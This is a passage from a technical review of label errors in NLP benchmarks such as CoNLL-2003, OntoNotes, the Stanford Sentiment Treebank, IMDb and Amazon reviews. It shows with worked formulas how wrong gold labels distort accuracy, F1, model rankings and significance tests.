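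With samples of 100, the 95% interval around 47% runs from about 37% to 57%, so the drop to 6% is far too large to be chance. A more serious weakness is that the two annotators who made CleanCoNLL also judged the errors. Rücker and Akbik call this "not ideal" but say they lacked the time to avoid it. If the model labelled a national team ORG and the original label was LOC, a judge who followed the new convention would have counted this as a label error. On CleanCoNLL, the judges were assessing their own decisions. The 47% may therefore overstate the share of label errors under the original guidelines, and the 6% may be too low. An outside team could test this by judging the same errors under both sets of rules.

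The 47% is a share of FLERT's errors, not a label error rate. Reiss and colleagues estimate that an F1 of 0.93 corresponds to about 400 errors on the test set. FLERT's F1 on the original data was about 0.94, which would mean roughly 340 errors, and 47% of those is about 160 mentions, or 2.8% of the test set. Rücker and Akbik changed or added many more labels in the test set, about 530. On most of the labels beyond those 160, the model had probably given the same answer as the original annotators, as one would expect if many of the changes concerned conventions that it could learn from the training set.

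### Checks from 2026

In *OntoKG*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked CleanCoNLL independently, using a program they built to sort Wikidata entries into broad categories without any CoNLL labels. For 5,429 entities with the same Wikidata entry in AIDA and CleanCoNLL, they compared each dataset's label with the program's category.

| Result | Entities |
|---|---|
| Both datasets and the program agree | 4,840 |
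| The program agrees with CleanCoNLL but not AIDA | 180 |
| The program agrees with AIDA but not CleanCoNLL | 23 |
| All three differ | 4 |
| The program differs from both datasets | 84 |
| The program found no category | 298 |

Where the datasets differed, the program's labels matched CleanCoNLL's nearly eight times as often as AIDA's. Li and colleagues take this as independent support for most of the corrections, but the evidence is weaker than that because Rücker and Akbik derived many of CleanCoNLL's labels from Wikidata, using the same two relations as the program ("instance of" and "subclass of"), which made agreement likely. Also, many of the 180 entities are national teams that AIDA labels LOC. The program labels them as organisations because Wikidata has separate entries for a country and its football team, but that doesn't make LOC a mistake under the original guidelines.

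The 23 cases in the other direction are more informative because the program disagreed with labels that came partly from its own source. Most are airports, mines, museums, ports and government buildings that CleanCoNLL had changed to ORG. Rücker and Akbik chose this label for airports deliberately, but admit that a reader might prefer LOC for *Atlanta* in "the flight to Atlanta". Of the 84 entities where the program differed from both datasets, 30 were linked to the wrong page. Li and colleagues do not count the other 54 as errors. These include central banks, which function as organisations but which Wikidata classes as places.

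Lin and colleagues were testing a method for choosing which labels an expert should check, and they used CleanCoNLL's labels in place of the expert's answers. Their 1.20% therefore does not come from a new audit either, and it reflects all of CleanCoNLL's conventions.

### OntoNotes 5.0

Some of the same problems occur in OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English dataset of labelled names, with two million tokens and 18 entity types. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, corrected nearly 10% of its sentences and about 8% of its mentions. They reread every mention of four rare types, such as laws and languages. For the other types, they looked for mentions containing unusual words and checked lists of frequent names and their types for odd pairings, such as *first* labelled as a person.

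These rates are higher than the 5.38% of sentences and 3.8% of mentions reported for CoNLL-2003, but wrong entity types are less common. Of the 11,257 mentions in the OntoNotes test set, 820 needed new boundaries only, 53 a new type only, and 19 both, so about 0.6% had the wrong type. In CoNLL-2003, the tag errors that Reiss and colleagues found affect about 1.8% of mentions.

Many of the boundary corrections in OntoNotes remove a leading *the*. Annotators often included the article, which clearly broke the written rule to mark *US* and not *the US*. Few readers would call this a mistake about what the text means, but exact matching penalizes a model as much for a mismatched article as for a completely wrong name. Elsewhere the guidelines were unclear, for instance on whether to include the possessive ending in "Boris Yelstin's successor".

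Some errors were more serious. In one part of the training set, the labels were misaligned with the words for more than 5,000 lines, and the same problem occurred in several other stretches, mainly in transcripts of telephone calls. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala had no systematic way to find names that the annotators had missed, and they left ambiguous cases alone, so the 8% does not include every error in the corpus.

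## Sentiment labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and review datasets

Nobody knows how many labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank are wrong. Researchers have rechecked the names in CoNLL-2003 several times, but nobody seems to have published a relabelling of all the treebank's sentences. The evidence comes from new labels for the development set, a check of some difficult sentences in the test set, and a measurement of how often crowdworkers agree with the gold labels.

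Label errors are also harder to define for sentiment than for named entities. Whether Durban is a city doesn't depend on the reader, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a lukewarm sentence is slightly positive or neutral. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank records readers' impressions, so often no rule can show that a label is wrong. Other datasets, such as IMDb, take their labels from reviewers' star ratings, which causes different problems.

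### From a slider to five classes

The treebank's sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published 10,662 excerpts from it in 2005, half of them labelled positive and half negative. Each label reflected the critic's overall opinion of the film, taken from the full review. Socher and colleagues collected new labels from readers instead. They used a parser, which split about 1,100 of the excerpts into more than one sentence and divided every sentence into phrases.

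Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each phrase with a slider. They saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence them. The slider started at neutral and had 25 positions, with seven marks from "very negative" to "very positive". Workers rarely used the two extremes or the positions between marks, so Socher and colleagues merged the scale into five classes.

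The published dataset gives each phrase the average of its three ratings, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The boundaries between classes are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a phrase is neutral if its average is above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, which make up 2,242 of the treebank's 11,855 sentences (19%).

If the slider positions are numbered from 0 to 24, neutral is 12 and adjacent marks are four steps apart. The score is the average of the three ratings divided by 24.

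| Three ratings | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat positive, somewhat positive, neutral | (16 + 16 + 12) / 72 = 0.611 | Positive |
| Somewhat positive, somewhat positive, one step below neutral | (16 + 16 + 11) / 72 = 0.597 | Neutral |
| Somewhat positive, somewhat positive, somewhat negative | (16 + 16 + 8) / 72 = 0.556 | Neutral |
| Positive, neutral, negative | (20 + 12 + 4) / 72 = 0.500 | Neutral |
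| Neutral, neutral, neutral | (12 + 12 + 12) / 72 = 0.500 | Neutral |

In the first two rows, changing one worker's rating by a single step changes the class and determines whether the sentence appears in SST-2. In the third row, the label is neutral, although two of the three workers rated the sentence positive and none rated it neutral. A majority vote would have made it positive. The last two rows have the same score, although the workers disagreed completely in one and agreed completely in the other.

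### Mixed reviews and fragments

Film critics often praise one thing and criticise another in the same sentence. The slider has no position for mixed feelings, so a worker has to choose the side that seems stronger or leave the slider near the middle. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) studied sentences from six sentiment datasets, including the treebank, that four programs had all misclassified. They found that 185 expressed mixed sentiment. The gold label was neutral for 45% of these and positive or negative for the rest, so annotators do not seem to have labelled such cases consistently.

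Fragments are hard to label because a worker who sees a phrase alone may not know what it refers to. Socher and colleagues illustrate their slider with the phrase "phenomenal fantasy best sellers", which could be praise for a film or for the books it was based on. The copy of SST-2 on Hugging Face has 67,349 training examples, most of which are phrases. One of them, "hide new secretions from the parental units", is labeled negative, though it seems to describe something a character does and contains no opinion of the film.

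These fragments affect training more than evaluation, because the development and test sets of SST-2 contain only whole sentences. But those sentences come from longer reviews, and a reader may need the rest of the review to recognise a joke or a comparison.

### New labels for the development set

Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) did the most thorough recheck of the treebank while building *DynaSent*, a collection of sentences meant to be hard for existing sentiment models. They noticed that models did poorly on the neutral class of older datasets, and suspected that this class mixed several different things. To check, they had crowdworkers relabel the treebank's whole development set.

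Five workers rated each sentence as positive, negative, having no sentiment, or mixed with no clear overall sentiment. If at least three gave the same answer, it became the new label. Otherwise, the sentence had no majority label. The table compares the results with the treebank's original labels, after merging its five classes into three.

| New label | Originally positive | Originally negative | Originally neutral |
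|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 2 | 64 |
| Negative | 5 | 359 | 57 |
| No sentiment | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixed | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| No majority | 15 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 444 | 428 | 229 |

The new workers confirmed 83% of the positive labels and 84% of the negative ones, but only 19% of the neutral ones. Of the sentences originally labeled neutral, they labeled 64 positive, 57 negative and 44 neutral.

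Some of the neutral labels look like mistakes. "Barely gets off the ground" is neutral in the treebank, but all five new workers called it negative. They also agreed that a sentence recommending a film for its "spasms of absurdist humor" was positive. Other differences come from the design of the two tasks. Three readers who find a sentence faintly positive may give it an average of 0.56, which makes it neutral in the treebank. The workers for DynaSent could not indicate strength, so they would probably have called the same sentence positive. A neutral label for a mixed sentence is not an error either, because the treebank's scale had no better option. The label error rate for the neutral class is therefore far lower than 81%, the share of neutral labels that the workers did not confirm.

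The results look much better for SST-2, which leaves out the neutral sentences. Of its 872 development sentences, the new workers confirmed the labels of 726 (83.3%) and reversed only seven (0.8%). They judged 69 to be mixed and 31 to have no sentiment, and reached no majority on 39. The seven reversals include "Hilariously inept and ridiculous", which the treebank labels positive, and a sentence about "Moretti's compelling anatomy of grief", which it labels negative. In the second case, the original workers may have reacted to the sad subject instead of the critic's praise. Four of the five new workers supported the new label in four of the reversals, and three did in the other three.

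The label error rate for the SST-2 development set therefore depends on how many of the 139 labels that the new workers neither confirmed nor reversed are wrong. The rate is about 0.8% if none of them are and 16.7% if all of them are. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth by the treebank's own standard, because workers asked for an overall impression can reasonably give a positive label to a mixed sentence that leans slightly positive.

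Potts and colleagues believe the comparison favours their labels. They had an interest in this result because they were arguing that DynaSent had a more coherent neutral class, although Christopher Potts had also helped to create the treebank. The new labels had more raters per sentence, and the researchers removed workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. That rule excludes careless workers, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely reads reviews in an unusual way.

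### Sentences that four programs missed

Barnes and colleagues trained four programs to predict all five classes, ranging from a simple word-counting classifier to BERT. All four programs disagreed with the gold label on 452 of the treebank's 2,210 test sentences. The researchers then judged the sentiment of those 452 sentences themselves and found that 91 had clearly incorrect gold labels, or 4.1% of the test set. They removed these, which left 361.

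The true rate for SST-5 is probably higher than 4.1%, because Barnes and colleagues checked only a fifth of the test sentences. Their sample left out a mislabelled sentence if even one of the four programs gave the same wrong label. They also counted only clearly incorrect labels, so their figure probably omits most confusions between neighbouring classes such as positive and very positive. However, other readers might have accepted some of the 91 labels.

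The label error rate may be lower for SST-2 than for SST-5. SST-2 drops the neutral class, whose labels the DynaSent workers disputed most, and merges the degrees of sentiment, so labeling a positive sentence "very positive" is no longer an error. Neither study gives an error rate for the training set.

### The human score on SST-2

A third figure comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which measured how well people do on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Crowdworkers answered 500 randomly chosen test questions from most of the tasks, including SST-2, after each had practised on 20 examples whose correct answers they could look up. Five workers labelled each test sentence, and their majority answer matched the gold label for 97.8% of the SST-2 sentences.

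The workers' majority label differed from the gold label on 11 of the 500 sentences (2.2%), and in each case either label could be wrong. The workers may have misread a sarcastic sentence that the original annotators understood. Both groups may also have misread a sentence in the same way, in which case a wrong gold label counts as a success for the workers. The practice examples make such agreement more likely, because they taught the workers what kind of answer the dataset expects.

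Whenever all five workers agreed, their answer matched the gold label, so all 11 mismatches were sentences on which the workers were divided. BERT also did better on the sentences with unanimous answers, matching 97.5% of the gold labels compared with 94.9% on the full test set. This suggests that sentences that divide people are also difficult for models, whether or not their labels are wrong.

The human score is much higher than the 83.3% of SST-2 labels that the DynaSent workers confirmed, mainly because the two groups had different options. Nangia and Bowman's workers had to choose between positive and negative even when they found a sentence evenly mixed, while the DynaSent workers could label it mixed. Of the 733 SST-2 sentences that the DynaSent majority judged positive or negative, 726 (99.0%) had the same original label. The two studies are therefore consistent, and readers nearly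 always agree with the treebank when a sentence is clearly positive or negative.

The human score also combines five answers, and a single worker would normally score lower. With a sample of 500 sentences, the 95% interval for the mismatch rate is about 0.9% to 3.5%.

### The 4.92% that researchers added themselves

To test detection methods, Klie and colleagues randomly mislabelled 420 of 8,544 sentences from the treebank, or 4.92%. They chose about 5% because it resembled the error rates that others had reported for the Penn Treebank and CoNLL-2003. Their table also gives rates for IMDb and CoNLL-2003 that come from manual corrections, so a reader who misses the letter marking each type of error could easily mistake 4.92% for the treebank's original error rate.

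Klie and colleagues treated all the other labels as correct, after inspecting the data and judging the labels to be of very high quality. But the 8,544 sentences are the full training set, including the neutral ones, and the experiment used only two classes, so Klie and colleagues seem to have labeled the neutral sentences positive or negative. Some of the labels that their detection methods flagged and they counted as false alarms may have been real errors.

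### Labels from star ratings

IMDb and Amazon reviews come with a rating from the person who wrote the text, so dataset makers can use the ratings as labels and do not have to pay annotators. The IMDb dataset labels reviews with one to four stars as negative and those with seven to ten as positive, and leaves out reviews in between. The version of the Amazon data used to study label errors has three classes, with one star for negative, three for neutral and five for positive.

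A rating can accurately record a reviewer's opinion and still be the wrong label for the text. Chong and colleagues cite an Amazon customer who complains that a redesigned product has only a thin layer of sponge, is already wearing out and does not match its picture. The gold label is neutral because the customer gave it three stars. Perhaps the product was cheap or still did its job, but the review mentions only faults, and crowdworkers labeled it negative. A model that also labels it negative is marked wrong, even though that label is correct for the text.

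One IMDb review in the positive class calls a film disappointing and concludes that "the form was good, but the content pretty horrible". The reviewer praises the soundtrack and the production, so a high rating might be sincere. Another reviewer writes "Definitely would recommend", but the gold label is negative. This reviewer seems more likely to have chosen the wrong rating by mistake than to have meant a low one. Nobody asked the reviewers what they meant, so the dataset does not show which ratings were sincere and which were mistakes.

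The first kind is a label error only if the task is to classify the sentiment expressed in the text. If the task is to predict the author's rating, the gold label is correct even when the text gives no clue to it. Researchers usually describe these datasets as tests of sentiment classification, which suggests that the aim is to classify the text. The neutral class is especially doubtful, since a three-star rating can mean that the author has no strong feelings, has mixed feelings, or is unsure. Potts and colleagues point out that the middle of the treebank's scale contains much the same mixture.

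### Error rates in IMDb and Amazon reviews

The best-known error rates for these datasets come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag possibly mislabeled reviews, then had five crowdworkers judge each one. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

The method flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDb test set, and workers checked them all. It flagged 533,249 of the nearly ten million Amazon reviews, too many to check, so workers checked a random sample of 1,000 and rejected 732 of the labels. Applying that share to all the flagged reviews gives about 390,000 errors, or 3.9% of the dataset. The table also gives the results of Chong and colleagues' recheck of the IMDb reviews and the Amazon sample. The percentages are shares of the whole IMDb test set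 and the whole Amazon dataset.

| | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| First check, original label not upheld | 725 reviews (2.90%) | 732 of 1,000 (3.90%) |
| First check, workers agreed on another label | 173 reviews (0.69%) | 302 of 1,000 (1.61%) |
| Recheck, original label not upheld | 541 reviews (2.16%) | 510 of 1,000 (2.72%) |
| Recheck, workers agreed on another label | 183 reviews (0.73%) | 357 of 1,000 (1.90%) |

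The published error rates of 2.90% for IMDb and 3.90% for Amazon include many reviews on which the workers could not agree. In the first check of IMDb, the workers reached no majority on a replacement label for 552 of the 725 supposed errors. Some of those reviews may be ambiguous, but in other cases the workers were careless. Chong and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first check, kappa was 0.131 for IMDb and 0.014 for Amazon. The safeguards that Chong and colleagues added raised it to 0.464 for IMDb and 0.556 for Amazon.

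More individual verdicts changed than the totals show. Workers in the first check agreed on a new label for 173 IMDb reviews, but the second group agreed on a new label for only 105 of these and upheld the original label for 24. The first group upheld 268 labels in the Amazon sample, and the second group rejected 106 of them. Sampling error for Amazon is small by comparison. The 95% interval around the first check's 3.9% is about 3.8% to 4.1%, well above the recheck's 2.7%.

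The workers could also label a review neutral or off-topic, although IMDb has neither class. A seven-star review with many reservations could therefore count as an error because most workers found it neutral, even if they would have chosen positive had the only options been positive and negative. The rate at which workers agreed on a different label is a more cautious measure, but it can also include reviews they labeled neutral.

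These checks miss any error the program did not flag. When Chong and colleagues instead used their pre-trained models to choose which IMDb reviews to check, workers rejected about 900 labels, or 3.6% of the test set, compared with 2.16% for the original flags under the same rules.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller measured how many errors their procedure missed in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Experts examined 1,000 pictures that the procedure had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimated error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%, which shows that a rate based only on flagged items can be far too low. In more than half of the newly found cases, the picture showed two things that both had a valid label, a problem similar to that of mixed reviews. They report no similar check for IMDb or Amazon, and the ImageNet result cannot be applied to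 those datasets because film reviews have only two classes and photographs have a thousand.

### Relabelling tweets with the author in mind

Xiao, Zhao and Shu argue in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) that a sentiment label should record what the author felt, as a star rating does. Readers who see only one short text may misjudge that feeling. They therefore took tweets from an existing dataset about sentiment towards particular topics and looked up other posts by the same people. Three annotators read each tweet with two further posts, used search engines when they lacked background knowledge, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The annotators judged 28 of the 120 original labels (23.3%) to be wrong.

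They found an even higher error rate, 31.7% of 491 tweets, in a dataset that records whether a writer supports or opposes a cause. One tweet calls God "utterly powerless without Human intervention" and is labeled as opposing atheism, although the writer's other tweets defend atheism. Many other errors involved the hashtag #repealthe8th, which called for the repeal of Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. An annotator who did not know Irish politics could easily misunderstand it.

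The rate for sentiment is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 31%, and the 120 tweets were not a random sample. The researchers chose two tweets for each of 60 topics, one positive and one negative where possible, and could use only tweets still online. They also assumed that a person's feelings about a topic stay the same over the period the posts cover, usually up to two years. A football fan who criticises the team after a defeat might still support it, so the new procedure could label an angry tweet positive.

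The 2025 guidelines let annotators reject a natural reading of a tweet if the author's other posts point the other way. For IMDb and Amazon, crowdworkers relied on the text instead and rejected an author's own rating if the text did not support it. The 23.3% for tweets and the 2.90% for IMDb therefore measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the tweets were labelled less carefully.

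## How a label error rate changes a score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items and 30 of its gold labels are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer matches the other 970 labels and scores 97%. In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *e*.

Real models also make mistakes of their own, so there are five possible outcomes for each item.

| Gold label | Model's answer | Result | Effect on the score |
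|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Match | None |
| Right | Wrong | Measured error | None |
| Wrong | Right | Measured error | Too low |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Match | Too high |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Measured error | None |

Only items with wrong labels can be scored incorrectly, so measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by at most the label error rate, *e*. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 97% could score anywhere from 94% to 100%. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* gives an extreme example. A tagger that scores 100% on a test set with 5% wrong tags has a true error rate of 5%, because it has reproduced every wrong tag.

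### Random errors make gaps look smaller

With two classes and random label errors, a model with true accuracy *a* matches the gold label in two situations. Either both are right, or both are wrong, in which case they must agree because there is only one wrong answer. Its expected measured accuracy *m* is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

Take *e* = 3% and two models with true accuracies of 98% and 97%:

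- 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.12%
- 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 94.18%

Both scores are almost three points too low, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 1 point to 0.94. A label error rate of *e* always multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e*, so the better model stays ahead on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. On a particular test set, the wrong labels could still favour the weaker model by chance.

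Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for any number of classes. With *c* classes and an error rate of *e*, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *ce*/(*c* − 1). At an error rate of 3%, this factor is about 0.97 for the 48 tags of the Penn Treebank and 0.94 for two classes. Toner and Storkey tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, after changing 36% of the labels at random. At that error rate, a true gap of 10 points should look like a gap of 6. A network's true and measured accuracy throughout its training lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

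Anyone who knows *e* can also run the two-class formula backwards to estimate true accuracy:

*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

For example, a score of 95.12% gives (0.9512 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 98%. Rogan and Gladen published a more general version of this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does the same, and estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also judged. Dividing by 1 − 2*e* magnifies any uncertainty in the score. The uncertainty grows by 6% when the error rate is 3%, and fivefold when it is 40%.

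### Errors that a model can learn

Toner and Storkey prove that only completely random label errors guarantee that the better model stays ahead, on average, for every possible set of models and data.

Errors that mostly affect one class are enough to break the guarantee. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a common way to model such errors, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on an item's true class. Suppose half the reviews in a test set are positive, and annotators mislabel 6% of the positive reviews as negative but label all the negative ones correctly. The overall error rate is then 3%. Two models each have a true accuracy of 96%, but the first errs only by calling positive reviews negative, and the second only by calling negative reviews positive. The first will score 93.5% on average, because some of its mistakes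 match the annotators', and the second will score 93.0%.

A model gains much more if it has learned the dataset's systematic errors from the training set. Return to the 1,000 items with 30 wrong labels, and compare two models:

| | Model trained elsewhere | Model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on correctly labelled items | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong labels repeated | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
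| True accuracy | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 95.0% | 98.0% |

The less accurate model scores three points higher. A label error rate of *e* can move each model's score by up to *e* in either direction, so it can change the gap between two models by up to 2*e*, or 6 points in this example.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, found evidence that models learn real label errors. They trained a model on 400 CoNLL-2003 articles with the original labels, and again on the same articles with artificial errors that had the same mix of confused classes. They treated CleanCoNLL's labels as the true ones. When the errors were artificial, the model at first matched the true labels better than the faulty ones it was trained on, and memorised the errors only later. With the original labels, it matched the faulty labels better from the start. Merdjanovska and colleagues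 conclude that real errors follow patterns that a model can learn. However, some of the labels counted as errors follow conventions that CleanCoNLL changed, such as the label for national teams. A consistent convention is easy to learn, so the experiment is weaker evidence that models learn annotators' slips.

Even without a guarantee, faulty labels may still rank models correctly in practice. Toner and Storkey used faulty labels to decide when to stop training a neural network. In 93% of their tests, the result was about as good as with correct labels, even though many of the errors were not uniformly random. But when they used faulty labels to choose the size of a decision tree, a simpler kind of model, the chosen tree's true accuracy was 18% below the best available. In that test, 42% of the labels were wrong and the errors followed a fixed pattern. The successful tests also compared stages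 in the training of a single network, which probably share more mistakes than two models with different designs.

The correction formula does not solve this problem. When the same error rate is used for two models, the formula applies the same linear function to both scores and cannot change their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) studies when corrected scores favour the wrong model, and distinguishes between error rates estimated once for all models and rates estimated separately for each. A separate estimate can show that a model's wrong answers match the gold labels unusually often. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) similarly look for models that agree with probable label errors more often than expected, which suggests that a model has adapted to the dataset.

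### The bounds of Padró and Màrquez

Padró and Màrquez (1998), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, worked out how badly wrong labels could mislead people who compare part-of-speech taggers. Their calculation covers random and systematic errors alike. It uses three quantities:

- *t* is the tagger's accuracy on words with a correct gold tag.
- *u* is its accuracy on words with a wrong gold tag.
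- *p* is the chance that it repeats the wrong gold tag, given that its own tag is also wrong.

True accuracy *a* and measured accuracy *m* are then

*a* = (1 − *e*)*t* + *eu*

*m* = (1 − *e*)*t* + *e*(1 − *u*)*p*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

*a* = *m* + *eu* − *e*(1 − *u*)*p*

A researcher knows *m* and has an estimate of *e*, but usually doesn't know *u* or *p*, so can calculate only a range for *a*. The range runs from *m* − *ep*, if the tagger gets every wrongly tagged word wrong, to *m* + *e*, if it gets all those words right. If *m* is greater than 1 − *e*, the tagger must have repeated some of the wrong tags, which lowers the maximum to 1 − (*m* + *e* − 1)/*p*.

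In their example, a tagger scores 93% on ambiguous words (words that can take more than one tag), and 3% of the gold tags are wrong. Its true accuracy is between 93% and 96% if it never repeats a wrong gold tag (*p* = 0). The range widens to between 90% and 96% if the tagger repeats the wrong gold tag every time it errs on a mislabeled word (*p* = 1).

These ranges include some very unlikely cases, so Padró and Màrquez narrowed them before comparing two real taggers. An ambiguous word in their corpus had 2.5 possible tags on average. They assumed that a tagger does no better on wrongly tagged words than on other words, and at least as well as a random guess, which makes *u* at least 1/2.5 = 0.4. By similar reasoning, *p* is at least 1/(2.5 − 1) = 0.67.

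| Tagger | Measured accuracy | True accuracy if *p* = 0.67 | True accuracy if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses pairs of tags | 91.35% | 91.35% to 94.05% | 90.75% to 93.99% |
| Uses triples and learned rules | 92.82% | 92.82% to 95.60% | 92.22% to 95.55% |

*The paper gives 0.4 as the value of p for the third column, but the figures match 0.67.*

The ranges overlap, so Padró and Màrquez decline to call the second tagger better, although its lead of 1.47 points is statistically significant by the usual standard. They suggest that it may just have adapted better to the errors in the corpus.

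Their test is very cautious, as they acknowledge, because it lets *u* differ greatly between the two taggers. If *u* and *p* are the same for both, the true gap is the measured 1.47 points. For the taggers to be equally accurate overall, the simpler one's accuracy on the words the corpus tags wrongly would have to be 25 to 29 percentage points higher than the other's. That could happen if the other tagger had learned many of the corpus's mistakes, but the paper does not measure *u* for either tagger.

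The result also depends on the error rate. Padró and Màrquez took the estimate of 3% for all words and applied it to ambiguous words. On all words, the taggers scored 96.86% and 97.39%. If neither had any measured errors on unambiguous words, about 36% of the words were ambiguous. Wrong tags on 3% of those words would affect about 1.1% of all words, close to the 1.2% implied by Manning's audit of wrong and inconsistent tags. If instead 3% of all words had wrong tags, and all of these were ambiguous, the error rate among ambiguous words would be about 8% and the ranges would be much wider. Padró and Màrquez recommend testing on error-free text instead, and argue that a small amount could be enough.

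### How five labels can reverse a one-point lead

The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so a lead of one percentage point is about 9 sentences. Suppose models A and B give different answers on 41 sentences, and the gold label agrees with A on 25 of these and with B on 16. If five of the 25 labels are wrong, correcting them takes five matches from A and gives them to B, which then leads by 21 to 20. Each correction changes the gap by two, so five overturn a lead of nine. Wrong labels on sentences where the models agree don't affect the gap.

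Five sentences are only 0.6% of the development set, and the crowdworkers who relabelled it for DynaSent reversed seven labels. But the models' ranking changes only if most of the errors favour the same model. Even if the models disagreed on all seven of those sentences, at least six of the labels would have to favour A. The chance of that is about 6% if each label was equally likely to favour either model, and higher if A has learned patterns in the dataset's labels that B has not.

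Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, applied similar reasoning to BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. They estimate that 37% of the gold queries in its development set are wrong, or about 564 of 1,534. Correcting one query changes the gap between two systems by at most 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. If *n* queries are wrong and each correction is equally likely to help either system, the changes partly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of at most

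2√*n* / *N*

This is 3.1 percentage points for BIRD. A system therefore needs a lead of 5.09 points at the 95% confidence level, and the top system leads each of the next 20 by less than that. For SST-2, which has seven wrong labels among 872, the required lead by the same formula is about 1.0 point.

Zhou and colleagues call their threshold conservative, because similar systems often give the same answer and a correction then affects both equally. But the calculation assumes that corrections favour neither system on average. If one system has learned the benchmark's errors, even a lead above the threshold may be false.

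### Label error and sampling error

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test set. For a model that scores 97% on the 1,821 sentences of the SST-2 test set, the 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,821) ≈ 0.8 percentage points either way

If 1% of the labels were wrong, a nearly perfect model would score about one point lower, so a small label error rate can affect a score as much as sampling error does.

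Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise than comparing two separate scores. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain that the standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the items on which one model is right and the other wrong. If one model alone is right on *b* items and the other alone on *c* items, the test calculates

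(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the SST-2 example, 25 against 16 gives 81/41 ≈ 2.0, so A's lead could easily be chance even if every label is right. If the models had disagreed on only 15 sentences, with 12 matches for A and 3 for B, the lead would still be nine sentences, but the result would be 81/15 = 5.4, which is significant. Yet if five of the 12 labels that A matched were wrong, correcting them would put B ahead, 8 to 7. The test assumes that the gold labels are correct, so a significant result does not rule out label errors as the source of the lead.

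Card and colleagues estimated how large an improvement on SST-2 has to be for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The best model at the time scored 97.2%, and a new model would have needed to beat it by about 1.02 points. The average improvement claimed in the papers they surveyed was 0.57 points.

More data reduces sampling error. With ten times as many sentences, the margin of 0.8 points falls to about 0.25. But if similar annotators label the new sentences in the same way, the label error rate and its average effect on a score stay the same. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97% whether the test set has a thousand sentences or a million.

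Random label errors shrink the gap between two models' scores but don't reverse it, so a large enough test set will still show which model is better. With two classes and an error rate of 3%, the test set has to be only about 13% larger than one without errors to detect the same true gap. But if one model has learned systematic errors in the labels, a larger test set may only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

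The BIRD leaderboard, which ranks systems on both a public development set and a hidden test set, may be an example. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rankings of the top 30 systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated that tau should be about 0.41 if the hidden labels were clean and the development labels were as unreliable as estimated, but it was 0.664. The higher value may mean that both sets have the same kinds of label errors and that the same systems score higher on both by repeating them. It may also mean, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, that their method overstates the uncertainty in the development ranking.

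### What wrong gold mentions do to F1

For named entities, the cost of a label error depends on its type. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × matches / (predicted mentions + gold mentions)

The table shows the result for a perfect system on a text with 100 names and one fault in the gold labels.

| Fault in the gold labels | Matches | Predicted | Gold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or wrong boundaries | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99.0% |
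| Missing mention | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99.5% |
| Spurious mention | 100 | 100 | 101 | 99.5% |
| One name split into two mentions | 99 | 100 | 101 | 98.5% |

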